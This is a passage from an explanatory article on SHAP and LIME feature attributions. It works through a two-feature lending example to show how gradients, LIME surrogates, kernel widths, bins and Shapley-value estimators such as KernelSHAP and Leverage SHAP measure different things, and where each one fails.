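# SHAP and local linear explanations of machine-learning predictions: what they measure and where they fail

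## What are SHAP and local linear explanations for?

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) are methods for explaining single predictions of machine-learning models. A user supplies one case, such as a loan application or a patient's record, and the method returns a number for each input, positive if the input raised the model's output and negative if it lowered it. The inputs are called features, and examples include an applicant's income, a pixel in an image and a word in a text. The number for each feature is called its attribution. LIME gets its attributions from a surrogate, a simple linear model that approximates the complex one near the case, which is why the result is called a "local linear explanation". SHAP gets them from the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the people who produced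 it.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP and gave several reasons for interpreting a model's output. Interpretation helps users trust the model to the right degree, shows developers where it could be improved, and helps people understand the process that the model represents. These aims require different information. A developer looking for errors needs to know what the model does, whether or not it is correct, while a medical researcher studying a disease needs to know whether the patterns the model has learned are true of patients.

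### Models that people can read and models that they cannot

A trained model is a function that takes a value for each feature and returns one output, the prediction. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) defines this formally, with features numbered 1 to m, a domain of possible values for each feature, and a prediction function that assigns an output to every combination of values. The output may be a class, such as "approve" or "refuse", or a quantity, such as an amount of money. An explanation concerns one combination of values, called the explained input, and the output that the function assigns to it.

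To train a model, a developer chooses a general form with many adjustable numbers, and an algorithm adjusts those numbers until the outputs come close to the known outcomes of past cases. The numbers normally stay fixed after training, and a bank that owns such a model can print out all of them. Even with the full printout, a person usually cannot tell why a given applicant received a given prediction. SHAP and LIME address this problem, which is separate from the problem of secrecy.

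Linear models are the exception. A linear model has the form f(x) = b + w1·x1 + … + wm·xm, and the coefficient w1 is the change in the output when the first feature rises by one unit, whatever values the other features have. Suppose a lender offers 0.5·x1 + 0.25·x2, where x1 is the loan an applicant's income would support and x2 is the loan their collateral would support, all in tens of thousands of pounds. An applicant with the values (5, 1) gets an offer of 2.75, and a typical applicant, with the values (2, 4), gets 2. The first applicant's income-based amount is 3 higher than typical, which adds 1.5, and their collateral-based amount is 3 lower, which subtracts 0.75. Together these account for the whole difference of 0.75 between the offers.

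The coefficient alone is a poor guide to what mattered for this applicant, because its size depends on the units. If the lender recorded the first amount in pounds, w1 would shrink by a factor of ten thousand, but every offer would stay the same. Multiplying the coefficient by the feature's distance from a typical value removes this dependence on units. Lundberg and Lee show that SHAP reduces to this product for a linear model whose features are statistically independent.

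Gradient-boosted trees and neural networks, the two most familiar kinds of complex model, contain no number equivalent to w1. A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions about features ("is income above 3?") that ends in an output. Gradient boosting builds many such trees in sequence, training each to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. Income may appear in hundreds of questions across the trees, and each question affects only the applicants whose earlier answers led to it. A neural network passes the features through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then applies a non-linear step, such as replacing negative sums with zero. A large first-layer weight on income may have a large effect on the output for one applicant but none for another whose other features push the unit's sum below zero.

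Complex models are hard to explain partly because they have so many parameters, but mainly because the effect of one feature depends on the values of others. Lundberg and Lee wrote that "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself," and proposed explaining tree ensembles and deep networks with a second, simpler model. This explanation model adds a starting number to one number for each feature that is present. It has the form of a linear model, but it applies to only one input, and its numbers may change completely for another input.

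### The lending example

Two features are enough to produce an interaction. A more cautious lender calculates the same two amounts and offers the smaller one, so f = min(x1, x2). The applicant with (5, 1) now gets an offer of 1, and the typical applicant with (2, 4) gets 2. Why does the first applicant get 1?

Real credit models have more features, and nobody can check an explanation of them against a one-line rule. Here the reader knows the rule and can judge whether an attribution represents it fairly. It also helps to know what the lender would offer two more applicants, each with one value from each of the first two.

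| Applicant | Income supports (x1) | Collateral supports (x2) | Offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant in question | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Typical applicant | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Applicant's income, typical collateral | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Typical income, applicant's collateral | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Raising income from 2 to 5 increases the offer by 2 if collateral is 4, but doesn't change it if collateral is 1. Lowering collateral from 4 to 1 reduces the offer by 3 if income is 5, but by only 1 if income is 2. No single coefficient for income or for collateral fits all four rows. An attribution method still has to return one number for each feature, so it must combine these unequal effects or choose among them.

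"Why 1?" can also mean several things, each with a different answer that is true of the same rule. The applicant may be asking which of the two amounts set the offer, and the answer is collateral. The applicant may instead be asking why the offer differs from the typical applicant's. Income is then worth considering too, since the applicant's income is higher than the typical one and yet the offer is lower. Someone who wants a bigger loan may be asking what would raise the offer. More income would change nothing, but extra collateral would raise the offer pound for pound until the collateral supported 5.

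### One prediction, the whole model and the world

An explanation of this applicant's offer is a local explanation, and it can differ sharply from a description of the lender's rule. For the applicant with (5, 1), a small change in income has no effect and a small change in collateral has a full effect. The effects are reversed for the typical applicant, whose income is the smaller amount. To describe how income affects offers in general, the lender would need to know how many applicants are of each kind.

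*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, treats SHAP and LIME as tools for explaining one patient's predicted risk. For the model as a whole, it recommends partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes as one feature varies, and individual conditional expectation plots, which show the same curve for each patient. The guide advises against using SHAP to show the general relationship between a variable and predicted risk. It also advises against comparing attributions between patients from different subgroups, because the attributions are not calibrated across populations.

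Many researchers are less strict. *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (2026), a review of machine-learning studies in surgery, describes SHAP as a tool for both jobs, since analysts can compute attributions for every patient in a dataset and then summarise them. Such a summary shows which features the model often relies on, but it can hide differences between individual cases. If income were the smaller amount for half of the cautious lender's applicants and collateral for the other half, an average would make both features look moderately important, although for nearly every applicant only one of them limited the offer.

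A model can also differ from the world that its data came from, so an accurate explanation of the model may not be accurate about the world. The cautious lender's rule makes offers depend on collateral, and a correct explanation will reflect that, but the rule contains no evidence on whether people with more collateral are more likely to repay. Training on data makes a model reflect the world more closely, but not completely. If incomes are lower in certain postcodes and the lender did not record income, a model may learn that applicants from those postcodes default more often. An attribution to postcode would then describe the model accurately, but moving house would not make anyone a safer borrower. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* notes that in medicine, too, SHAP values capture the model's associations, and a feature may have a high value because it stands in for something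 that nobody measured.

Scientists often deliberately use explanations of a model to form hypotheses about nature, hoping that the model has found a regularity they have missed. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) reports a Scopus search that found 1,151 articles combining explanation methods with fields such as physics, biology and medicine. The researchers used language models to filter the abstracts for work that drew new scientific hypotheses from explanations. They counted 56 such papers, 39 of which relied on SHAP. That proportion probably overstates SHAP's share, because its name was one of the search terms. Using explanations to find hypotheses is reasonable provided that someone then tests them by other means, because a SHAP value contains no information on whether the model is right about nature.

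### Origins and use

In the early 1950s, the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the Shapley value to divide the gains from cooperation among players. Each player receives their average contribution over all the orders in which the players could have joined. Statisticians later used the idea to divide the explanatory power of a regression among its variables, which required retraining the model on every subset of them. In papers of 2010 and 2014, Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko applied it to individual predictions of any model. As Lundberg and Lee recount, their method avoids retraining by filling in missing features with values from the training data, and saves time by sampling combinations of features instead of working through them all. In 2016, Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin took a different approach with LIME, which approximates any model around one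 prediction. A year later, Lundberg and Lee argued that LIME, the Shapley-based methods and two techniques for neural networks all produce explanations of the same additive form, and that within this form only Shapley values meet three conditions they considered desirable. They released a software package, *shap*, with the paper.

SHAP has since become a standard tool, and some of the best figures on its use come from finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey of 118 firms that the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the firms using AI, 81% used some explanation method. General rankings of features were the most popular approach, at 72%, followed by SHAP at 64%, and more than half of the firms used three or more methods. Gradient boosting, whose parameters are hard to read, accounted for 32% of the AI uses that firms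 reported, far more than any other type of model. In the regulators' next survey, published in October 2026, 86% of the 196 respondents used AI, compared with 75% in 2024, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), although the mix of firms and the scope of the questions had changed.

Lending decisions are a modest part of this activity. A Bank of England survey, cited in Solicitors Journal's *Governing AI across the financial services sector*, found that 16% of firms used AI to assess credit risk and a further 19% planned to.

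Smaller samples from other fields also suggest that SHAP is widely used. Of the surgical studies in *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction*, 56 reported using an explanation method, and 26 of those used SHAP, more than any other method. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) covered studies that showed explanations to people. It found SHAP in 17 of them and the next most common method, Grad-CAM, which highlights regions of an image, in 7. Of the 15 language technology specialists interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 8 had used methods based on SHAP and 7 had used LIME. ClickHouse's *shap* page shows 7.5 million downloads of the software in a month and 301 million in total, but automated systems reinstall packages repeatedly, so the number of people using it must be far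 smaller.

Critics worry about SHAP partly because it is so widely used. Létoffé and colleagues call it ubiquitous and argue that its scores can mislead people who make high-stakes decisions. They accept Shapley's formula but object to the value function, the rule that determines what counts as the model's output when only some features are present. Each choice of rule leads to its own set of Shapley values. In the lending example, min(x1, x2) can't be computed without a second number, so someone has to decide what the offer would be for an applicant whose income supports 5 and whose collateral is missing.

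## What does a local linear explanation measure?

An analyst can explain the cautious lender's offer without removing either feature, which avoids the question of missing collateral. The analyst changes one feature slightly and measures how much the offer changes. As the change in the feature shrinks towards zero, the ratio of the change in the offer to the change in the feature approaches a partial derivative. The gradient lists these partial derivatives at the explained input, one per feature, and gives the exact linear approximation to a smooth model at that point. LIME also produces a linear approximation, but over a wider set of inputs, and the meaning of its coefficients depends heavily on which inputs those are.

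### Gradients and averaged gradients

At (5, 1), the rule min(x1, x2) has the gradient (0, 1), because small changes there affect the offer only through collateral. The linear approximation at that point is 1 + 0·(x1 − 5) + 1·(x2 − 1), which simplifies to x2. This is exact for every applicant whose collateral is the smaller amount. For the typical applicant, at (2, 4), it gives 4, but the lender offers 2.

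A gradient can therefore give the wrong answer for larger changes. If the first applicant's collateral rose from 1 to 8, the gradient would imply an offer of 8, but the lender would offer only 5. The zero for income has a different problem, called saturation. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) explains that a feature can have a strong effect overall and still have a tiny derivative at a particular input. The applicant's income is such a feature, because an income below 1 would reduce the offer.

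The gradient is an even worse measure when a model's output changes in steps. If the lender rounded every offer down to a whole number, the gradient would be zero for both features almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. Decision trees, random forests (averages of many trees) and gradient-boosted trees all have stepped outputs, so the plain gradient is useless for the type of model that UK financial firms reported using most.

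Neural networks usually have gradients, but these can be erratic. Smilkov and colleagues moved from one image to another that people could not tell apart from it, and followed the derivatives for a single pixel along the way. The derivatives swung sharply, although the network classified every intermediate image correctly. The researchers proposed SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to n copies of the input and averages the gradients:

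SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ ∇f(x + noise)

They found that noise with a standard deviation of 10–20% of the pixel range worked well, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still uses similar settings, with 5–20% noise and about 50 copies.

For the lending example, noise with a standard deviation of 2 gives an average gradient of about (0.08, 0.92), and a standard deviation of 4 gives (0.24, 0.76). The 0.08 is the share of noisy copies of the applicant in which income has become the smaller amount. For the actual applicant, a small change in income still has no effect. Some of the copies also could not be real applicants, since about three in ten at the lower noise level have negative collateral.

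It is hard to tell whether averaging removes error or information. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that scattered, random-looking pixels might be driving a network's decision. They had no known correct answer to compare against, so they judged the results by eye on 200 random images. They found SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than plain gradients, but this is weak evidence that the maps are more accurate.

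SmoothGrad can also be described as the limit of a linear surrogate, as Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) proved in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*. If an analyst draws noisy copies of an input, records the model's output for each and fits a linear model to the results, the fitted slopes converge to SmoothGrad's average gradient as the number of copies grows. They also showed that with more noise, the explanation changes less when the input changes. The equivalence requires a model with usable gradients. It fails for a step function, for example, because every sampled gradient is zero even though a line fitted across the step has a nonzero slope.

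### How LIME builds its surrogate

LIME (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*) needs only the ability to query the model, not its gradients. It first replaces the model's own features with on/off features that a person can understand, where "on" means "as in the explained input". It repeatedly switches some of these off at random, turns each resulting pattern back into a full input and runs the model on it. It then fits a linear surrogate to the outputs, giving more weight to samples closer to the explained input. The surrogate's coefficients are the attributions.

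In symbols, let z be a pattern of ones and zeros, x(z) the full input built from it, and g(z) = b0 + b1·z1 + … + bd·zd the surrogate. LIME chooses the coefficients that minimise

Σ π(z) · [f(x(z)) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

The bracket is the surrogate's error on one sample. The weight π(z) is typically exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ the kernel width. The penalty Ω discourages complicated surrogates. Ribeiro and colleagues allowed at most K non-zero coefficients. They chose the K features with lasso, a regression that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero, and then refitted without a penalty. By default, the released software uses a ridge penalty, a constant times the sum of the squared coefficients, which pulls all of them towards zero. With one kernel and no penalty, the same regression returns Shapley values.

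The steps differ for tables, text and images. Three papers reconstruct them from the released software: *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) and *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021).

| | Tables | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| "On" means | the value lies in the same bin as the explained input's | the word is present | the patch of similar pixels is intact |
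| "Off" means | the value comes from another bin | the word is gone from the whole document | the patch has its own average colour throughout |
| Sampling | a random bin for each feature, then a random value in that bin | a random number of words to delete, then a random choice of words | a coin toss for each patch |
| Distance | number of features in a different bin | cosine distance, which depends only on the share of words deleted | cosine distance, which depends only on the share of patches off |
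| Default number of samples | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |

For tables, the software by default divides each feature into four bins, each holding a quarter of the training data, so an explanation refers to a range such as "income between 4 and 6". The software also samples each feature independently, even if the features are closely correlated in the data. For text, removing a word removes every occurrence of it. For images, the user usually sees the five patches with the largest positive coefficients.

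Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two limits. First, on/off features cannot express every pattern. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", hiding patches of a photograph will not reveal the reason. Second, a model may be so nonlinear near the explained input that no linear surrogate is faithful to it. They suggested measuring how well the surrogate fits the samples it was trained on and showing the user the result.

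### Two surrogates for one offer

With two features there are only four on/off patterns, so the lending example needs no random sampling and no bins. "Off" means the typical applicant's value, so the reference is (2, 4). The model's outputs for the four patterns are the four offers already worked out. The last two columns show two surrogates' values for the same four cases.

| Income | Collateral | Lender's offer | Surrogate with equal weights | Surrogate with no weight on the last row |
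|---|---|---|---|---|
| on (5) | on (1) | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| on (5) | off (4) | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| off (2) | on (1) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| off (2) | off (4) | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |

With equal weights, the surrogate is 2.5 + 1·z1 − 2·z2. Income gets an attribution of 1 and collateral gets −2, but the surrogate predicts 1.5 for the applicant, whose true offer is 1. If the kernel gives no weight to the pattern with both features off, the surrogate is 4 + 0·z1 − 3·z2. This matches the applicant's offer exactly and gives income an attribution of 0, but it predicts 4 for the typical applicant instead of 2.

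Both are legitimate local linear explanations of the same offer, and there is a range of others between them. If each sample has the weight exp(−k/σ²), where k is the number of features switched off, a very wide kernel gives (1, −2), a width of 1 gives about (0.54, −2.46), and a very narrow kernel gives (0, −3). Measured fit does not show which is best. The narrow kernel gives a perfect fit because only three numbers are needed to match three points.

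Collateral has a positive gradient and a negative surrogate coefficient because the two are in different units. The gradient is the change in the offer per unit of extra collateral, while the coefficient is the change in the offer when the applicant's collateral, which is 3 lower, replaces the typical amount. Multiplying the gradient by the applicant's difference from the reference gives (0 × 3, 1 × −3), the same as the narrow kernel's (0, −3).

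That agreement is a coincidence. If typical collateral were 8, the gradient at (5, 1) would still be 1 and the product would be −7, but the narrow kernel would compare an offer of 1 with an offer of 5 and return −4.

### What the coefficients converge to

LIME estimates its coefficients from random samples, so they vary from run to run, but they approach fixed values as the number of samples grows. The main theoretical result in LIME's favour is that, for a linear model, each of these values is proportional to the model's partial derivative for that feature, so features the model does not use get zero. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) derived this in *Explaining the Explainer* for a simplified version of tabular LIME with Gaussian samples, Euclidean distance and no regularization.

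The constant of proportionality, however, differs between features. The researchers tested the model 10·x1 − 10·x2 with eight additional features that it does not use. The coefficients were about 11.4 for x1 and −4.1 for x2, although the two slopes are equal in size. When they changed the kernel width from 1 to 0.53, the coefficient for x2 became zero, while the one for x1 did not.

The bins cause this. For a linear model, the coefficient equals the slope times a difference: the feature's weighted average inside the explained input's bin minus its weighted average outside. At some widths the two averages are equal, so the coefficient is zero even though the feature affects the prediction.

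In the default software, the kernel width cannot do this to a linear model, as Garreau and von Luxburg showed in their second analysis, but the number of bins can. The other lender offers 0.5·x1 + 0.25·x2, where x1 is income. If past applicants' incomes run evenly from 0 to 10 and are split into five bins, an applicant at 5 falls in the middle bin, whose average is 5. The other four bins have averages of 1, 3, 7 and 9, which also average 5, so the explanation's coefficient for income is zero, although each extra unit of income adds half a unit to the offer. With four bins, the coefficient is −0.83 for an applicant just below 5 and +0.83 for one just above. In a simulation with ten features, they found that going from four bins to five brought every coefficient close to zero.

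The zero can fairly be read as a correct comparison between bins, since being in the middle bin does not raise the offer compared with being in the others. But few users will read a bar chart labelled with feature names that way. Because the surrogate uses bins rather than exact values, all inputs in the same set of bins also get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even when the model's outputs for them differ.

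For nonlinear models, the kernel width matters again. Garreau and von Luxburg varied it for a model trained on wine data and saw coefficients change sign. In a text example, Mardaoui and Garreau found that the word "came" counted against the prediction at a width of about 0.1 and in favour of it above 0.2. The default is 0.25, and they knew of no principled way to choose the width. Their results for simple text models were more reassuring. For a linear model, a word's coefficient is roughly the model's own coefficient times the word's score in the document, and for small decision trees, the words that decide the outcome get large coefficients.

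### How local is "local"?

As the kernel widens, a feature's coefficient approaches the model's average output over samples with that feature on, minus the average over samples with it off. The other features vary freely in both averages. This holds for both tables and images.

Garreau and Mardaoui analyzed a model that outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape spans four patches and switching a patch off turns it black, the explanation gives each of them a coefficient of about 1/8. Yet blacking out any one of them in the original image would change the output from 1 to 0. The coefficient is small because in most samples another part of the shape is already black.

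The weights are supposed to prevent this by favouring samples close to the explained input, but they have little effect in the default version for tables. A sample that shares no bin with the explained input still gets about half the weight of one that shares every bin, according to Garreau and von Luxburg's formula.

A narrower kernel limits how many features change at once, but each feature that changes still moves all the way to the reference. In the image version, each patch of a sample is taken whole from either the explained input or the reference. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, treated each image as a vector of pixel values and found that the distance from an image to its samples was typically about 0.7 times the length of the image's own vector. In the lending example, no sample has collateral between 1 and 4.

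A very narrow kernel can make every coefficient zero, which leaves no explanation. *S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) reports this result for a random forest trained on wine data, at a kernel width of 0.1. Almost all the weight fell on the explained input itself, and a flat surrogate fits a single point perfectly. The penalty then shrinks any remaining coefficients toward zero. With LIME's usual ridge penalty, a width of 0.25 and 5,000 samples spread evenly over the four lending patterns, collateral's coefficient shrinks from −3 to about −0.0004.

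### Why repeated runs disagree, and attempts at repair

Tan and colleagues concluded that LIME's weights cause much of its instability, although Ribeiro and colleagues had expected them to make it fairly robust to random sampling. Tan and colleagues considered an image with 20 patches and a kernel width of 0.25, taking the squared distance to be the number of patches switched off. A sample with one patch off has a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and a sample with half of them off has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Only about 2 random samples in 100,000 have fewer than two patches off. A run of 5,000 will usually contain none, so the penalty dominates the fit and the ranking of the patches depends on chance.

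The researchers then ran LIME with ten random seeds on each of 100 photographs. With more than 2,000 samples, two runs' lists of the 20 most important patches typically shared only about 11. The choice of distance may explain part of this disagreement. With the cosine distance that Garreau and Mardaoui describe as the software's default, an image with half its patches off keeps a weight of about 0.5 at the same width, so the weights do not collapse.

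Tan and colleagues' first repair is to build the kernel into the sampling, so that nearby patterns are drawn more often and all samples have equal weight. This converges to the same coefficients as LIME but gave stable results with 200–400 samples. It compares well with the earlier remedies they review. One replaces random samples with a cluster of similar training cases, which makes runs repeatable but may approximate the model poorly near the explained input. Another uses a statistical test to decide when there are enough samples, but takes a lot of computing time. None of these methods makes the target more local, so the coefficients can be perfectly repeatable and still not describe the model's behaviour near the explained input.

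Changing the target requires samples that are actually close to the input. Tan and colleagues' second proposal adds Gaussian noise to the input, so it needs no reference. Gaudel and colleagues' s-LIME lets features be partly switched off, for instance by darkening a patch slightly instead of blacking it out. As the width shrinks, s-LIME's coefficients approach the gradient instead of collapsing.

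For a neural network that classifies time series, s-LIME's surrogate explained 87% of the variation in the model's outputs, and LIME's explained 44%. This comparison favours s-LIME, because each surrogate was tested on samples from its own neighbourhood and smooth models are nearly linear over short distances. A fairer test used logistic regression models, whose important features are known. On the Compas criminal-justice data, s-LIME recovered all of these features and LIME recovered 52%. On diabetes data, s-LIME again recovered all of them and LIME recovered 88%.

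s-LIME also shares the gradient's weaknesses. On tree-based models it generally did little or no better than LIME, and at small widths it returned zeros because the gradient is zero. It does not work for text because a word cannot be partly removed.

These mixed results reflect a general obstacle. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight popular methods, including gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME and a version of SHAP, all amount to linear fits over different neighbourhoods. They also proved that if no linear model can match the original model everywhere, any surrogate that fits well in one neighbourhood must fit badly in another. It therefore makes sense to look for the best explanation only after specifying the neighbourhood.

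An analyst can respond by tuning the width separately for each input, and Gaudel and colleagues' results suggest this may be necessary. For three time series given to the same neural network, s-LIME fitted best at widths of 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02. But the analyst can then no longer safely compare attributions across inputs, because they describe neighbourhoods of very different sizes.

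## What does a SHAP value measure, and how is it computed?

SHAP compares the input being explained with a reference, which is the input or set of inputs that supplies values for absent features. It divides the difference between their predictions among the features. The calculation uses every mixture of the explained input and the reference, so it covers the whole range between them instead of a chosen neighbourhood, and there is no kernel width to tune.

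### An average over orders

A coalition is a set of features that keep their values from the explained input while the rest count as absent. The value function, v, gives the model's output for each coalition. With a single reference, each absent feature takes the reference's value and the model runs as usual. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate this with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's contribution to a group is the group's profit with that employee minus its profit without them, and it can differ from group to group.

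For feature i among d features, the Shapley value, which averages these contributions over all orders of arrival, is

φi = Σ [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over all coalitions S that exclude i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the proportion of the d! orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second bracket is the contribution of i when it joins S.

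In the lending example, the reference is the typical applicant, (2, 4). The value v is 2 with neither feature present, 4 with income alone, 1 with collateral alone and 1 with both. The two features can be added in two orders, income first or collateral first.

| Order | Contribution of income | Contribution of collateral |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 4 − 2 = 2 | 1 − 4 = −3 |
| Collateral first | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 2 = −1 |
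| Average | 1 | −2 |

The SHAP values are +1 for income and −2 for collateral. They add up to −1, which is the applicant's offer (1) minus the typical applicant's offer (2). This property, called efficiency, holds for any model because the intermediate values cancel within each order.

The two numbers explain only why the offer is 1 rather than 2. Income's +1 is the average of its contributions in the two orders, 2 and 0, so an applicant who read it as "my income added £10,000 to my offer" would be wrong in both orders.

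### The construction in the SHAP paper

Lundberg and Lee began with the same additive form as LIME's surrogate, g(z) = φ0 + φ1·z1 + … + φd·zd, and set three conditions. Local accuracy requires g to equal the model's prediction when every feature is present. Missingness requires a feature that is absent from the explained input to have an attribution of zero. Consistency requires that a feature's attribution not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much to every coalition as before. Only Shapley values satisfy all three. The proof takes the value function as given, so it does not establish which one to choose, and critics dispute how much the conditions justify.

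Consistency is the least obvious condition, and *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) gives an example of a method that violates it. A tree outputs a risk of 80 for patients with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else. The four possible groups of patients are equally large, so the average output is 20. The older Saabas method follows a patient's path down the tree and credits each feature with the change in average output at its split. This tree splits on fever first, so for a patient with both symptoms, fever gets 20 and cough gets 40. A second tree outputs the same risks plus 10 for everyone with a cough. Cough now matters more, but this tree splits on cough first, so cough's attribution falls to 25 while fever gets 40. The Shapley values for the same patient are 30 for each symptom in the first tree, and 35 for cough and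 30 for fever in the second. The Saabas method violates consistency because it uses only the order in which the tree splits on the features.

Lundberg and Lee defined the value function, v, as the model's expected output given the values of the features that are present. This is hard to estimate, so they offered simplifications. If features are independent, an analyst can draw the absent ones from the data without regard to the present ones. If the model is also linear, the analyst can simply set the absent ones to their averages. Most software draws absent features independently of the present ones, which gives marginal SHAP, whereas the original definition gives conditional SHAP. The two can differ considerably when features are correlated. In marginal SHAP with many reference rows, v is the average output over the rows, and the result equals the average of the SHAP values that each row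 would give on its own, as Chen and colleagues note.

Linear models need no averaging over orders, because a feature contributes the same amount whichever features came before it. This is why marginal SHAP reduces to the product already described,

φj = wj · (xj − E[xj])

where E[xj] is the feature's average in the reference. The starting number φ0 then has to be the average prediction, which is 2 for the lender who offers 0.5·x1 + 0.25·x2. Lundberg and Lee's own statement of the result gives φ0 as the model's constant b, which is 0 for this lender and would make the explanation add up to 0.75 instead of 2.75.

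### Why a weighted regression returns Shapley values

KernelSHAP, the general-purpose method in the SHAP paper, is LIME's regression with no penalty and with different weights. A coalition with s of the d features present gets the weight

π(s) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, s) · s · (d − s) ]

where C(d, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. The weight is infinite when s is 0 or d, which forces the surrogate to match both the reference prediction and the explained prediction exactly. With ten features, a coalition of one or nine features weighs 70 times as much as a coalition of five. LIME's weights fall steadily with distance from the explained input, but the Shapley kernel gives inputs close to the reference as much weight as inputs close to the explained one.

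For the cautious lender, the surrogate must equal 2 with neither feature and 1 with both. The best surrogate that meets these constraints is 2 + 1·z1 − 2·z2, whose coefficients are the SHAP values. It predicts 3 for income alone and 0 for collateral alone, where the actual offers are 4 and 1, so both predictions are too low by 1. LIME's regression with equal weights also gave slopes of 1 and −2, but its intercept was 2.5. Its slopes always match the SHAP values when there are two features, but generally don't when there are more.

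Lundberg and Lee explained the connection by observing that a Shapley value is a difference of averages, and that an average is itself a least-squares fit. A direct check is also short. Take any two features, i and j. Coalitions that contain both or neither have no effect on the gap between the regression's coefficients for them. What remains is

φi − φj = Σ [ t! · (d − t − 2)! / (d − 1)! ] · [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) ]

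where T runs over the coalitions that contain neither feature and t is the size of T. Subtracting one Shapley formula from the other gives exactly the same expression. Since all the gaps agree and both sets of numbers have the same total, the numbers themselves agree. In the lending example the gap is 4 − 1 = 3 and the total is −1, which leaves only 1 and −2.

### Estimating the values from samples

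The regression is exact when it includes every coalition, but d features have 2^d coalitions, which is more than a million for 20 features and more than a billion for 30. The model must also run once per reference row for each coalition. For most models with many features, software therefore estimates the values from samples.

Permutation sampling draws a random order of the features, starts from the reference and switches the features on one at a time, recording how much the output changes at each step. Averaging these changes over many orders gives unbiased estimates that approach the exact values as the number of orders grows. For the cautious lender, a single order gives either (2, −3) or (0, −1). Both have the correct total, so an estimate can satisfy efficiency without being accurate.

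KernelSHAP samples coalitions instead of orders and fits the regression to that sample. It needs fewer model runs because each coalition's output helps determine every attribution. Lundberg and Lee compared the methods on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used only 3 of 100, and repeated each estimate 200 times. KernelSHAP was more accurate than the older sampling method for the same number of model runs, especially with an added lasso penalty. In some cases LIME's values converged to clearly different numbers, as expected from a regression with different weights.

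*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) improved the choice of coalitions. KernelSHAP samples coalitions in proportion to the Shapley kernel, which favours very small and very large ones, and Musco and Witter call this a heuristic. They calculated each coalition's leverage score, a standard measure of how much one row can influence a regression, and found that it depends only on the number of coalitions of the same size. Sampling by leverage therefore only requires choosing a size uniformly at random and then a random coalition of that size. They proved that a number of model runs proportional to d·log d is enough for a fixed level of accuracy in the regression. The resulting bound on the attribution error is weaker when no additive surrogate fits the coalition values well.

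The experiments used eight datasets and tree models, for which exact SHAP values can be calculated. Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the KernelSHAP in the standard software. On data about crime in American communities, with ten model runs per feature, the average relative squared error was 0.118 for basic KernelSHAP, 0.023 for the software's version and 0.014 for Leverage SHAP. Most of the improvement over basic KernelSHAP thus came from two refinements that the software already had. It avoids drawing the same coalition twice, and it uses paired sampling, in which each sampled coalition is used together with its complement, the coalition of all the other features.

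It was unclear why pairing helps so much until *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) proved that Shapley values depend only on the differences between the model's outputs for coalitions and for their complements. In the lending example, income alone minus collateral alone is 3, and both features minus neither is −1. Income's SHAP value is half the sum of these, which is 1. Raising both single-feature offers by 10 would not change the differences, so a lender who offered 2, 14, 11 and 1 in the four cases would have the same SHAP values as the cautious lender, despite following a very different rule. Pairing keeps the regression from fitting the part of the model's behaviour that cannot affect the SHAP values.

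Newer estimators also fit interactions between features. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds products of features to the regression and reports better accuracy than KernelSHAP and permutation sampling, but the number of products quickly becomes unmanageable. OddSHAP first uses boosted trees to find important interactions, then keeps only those that can affect Shapley values. Fumagalli and colleagues, who developed OddSHAP, tested it on eight problems with 14 to 101 features, using about 100 evaluations of the value function per feature. It had the best average rank, 1.5, compared with 3.25 for Leverage SHAP and 5.62 for permutation sampling. Its advantage requires a fairly large evaluation budget, and another recent method beat it on two of the eight problems.

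All of these methods take the value function as fixed. A better choice of coalitions brings the estimate closer to the exact Shapley values for a given set of reference rows, but it cannot correct for an unrepresentative set.

### TreeSHAP in two versions

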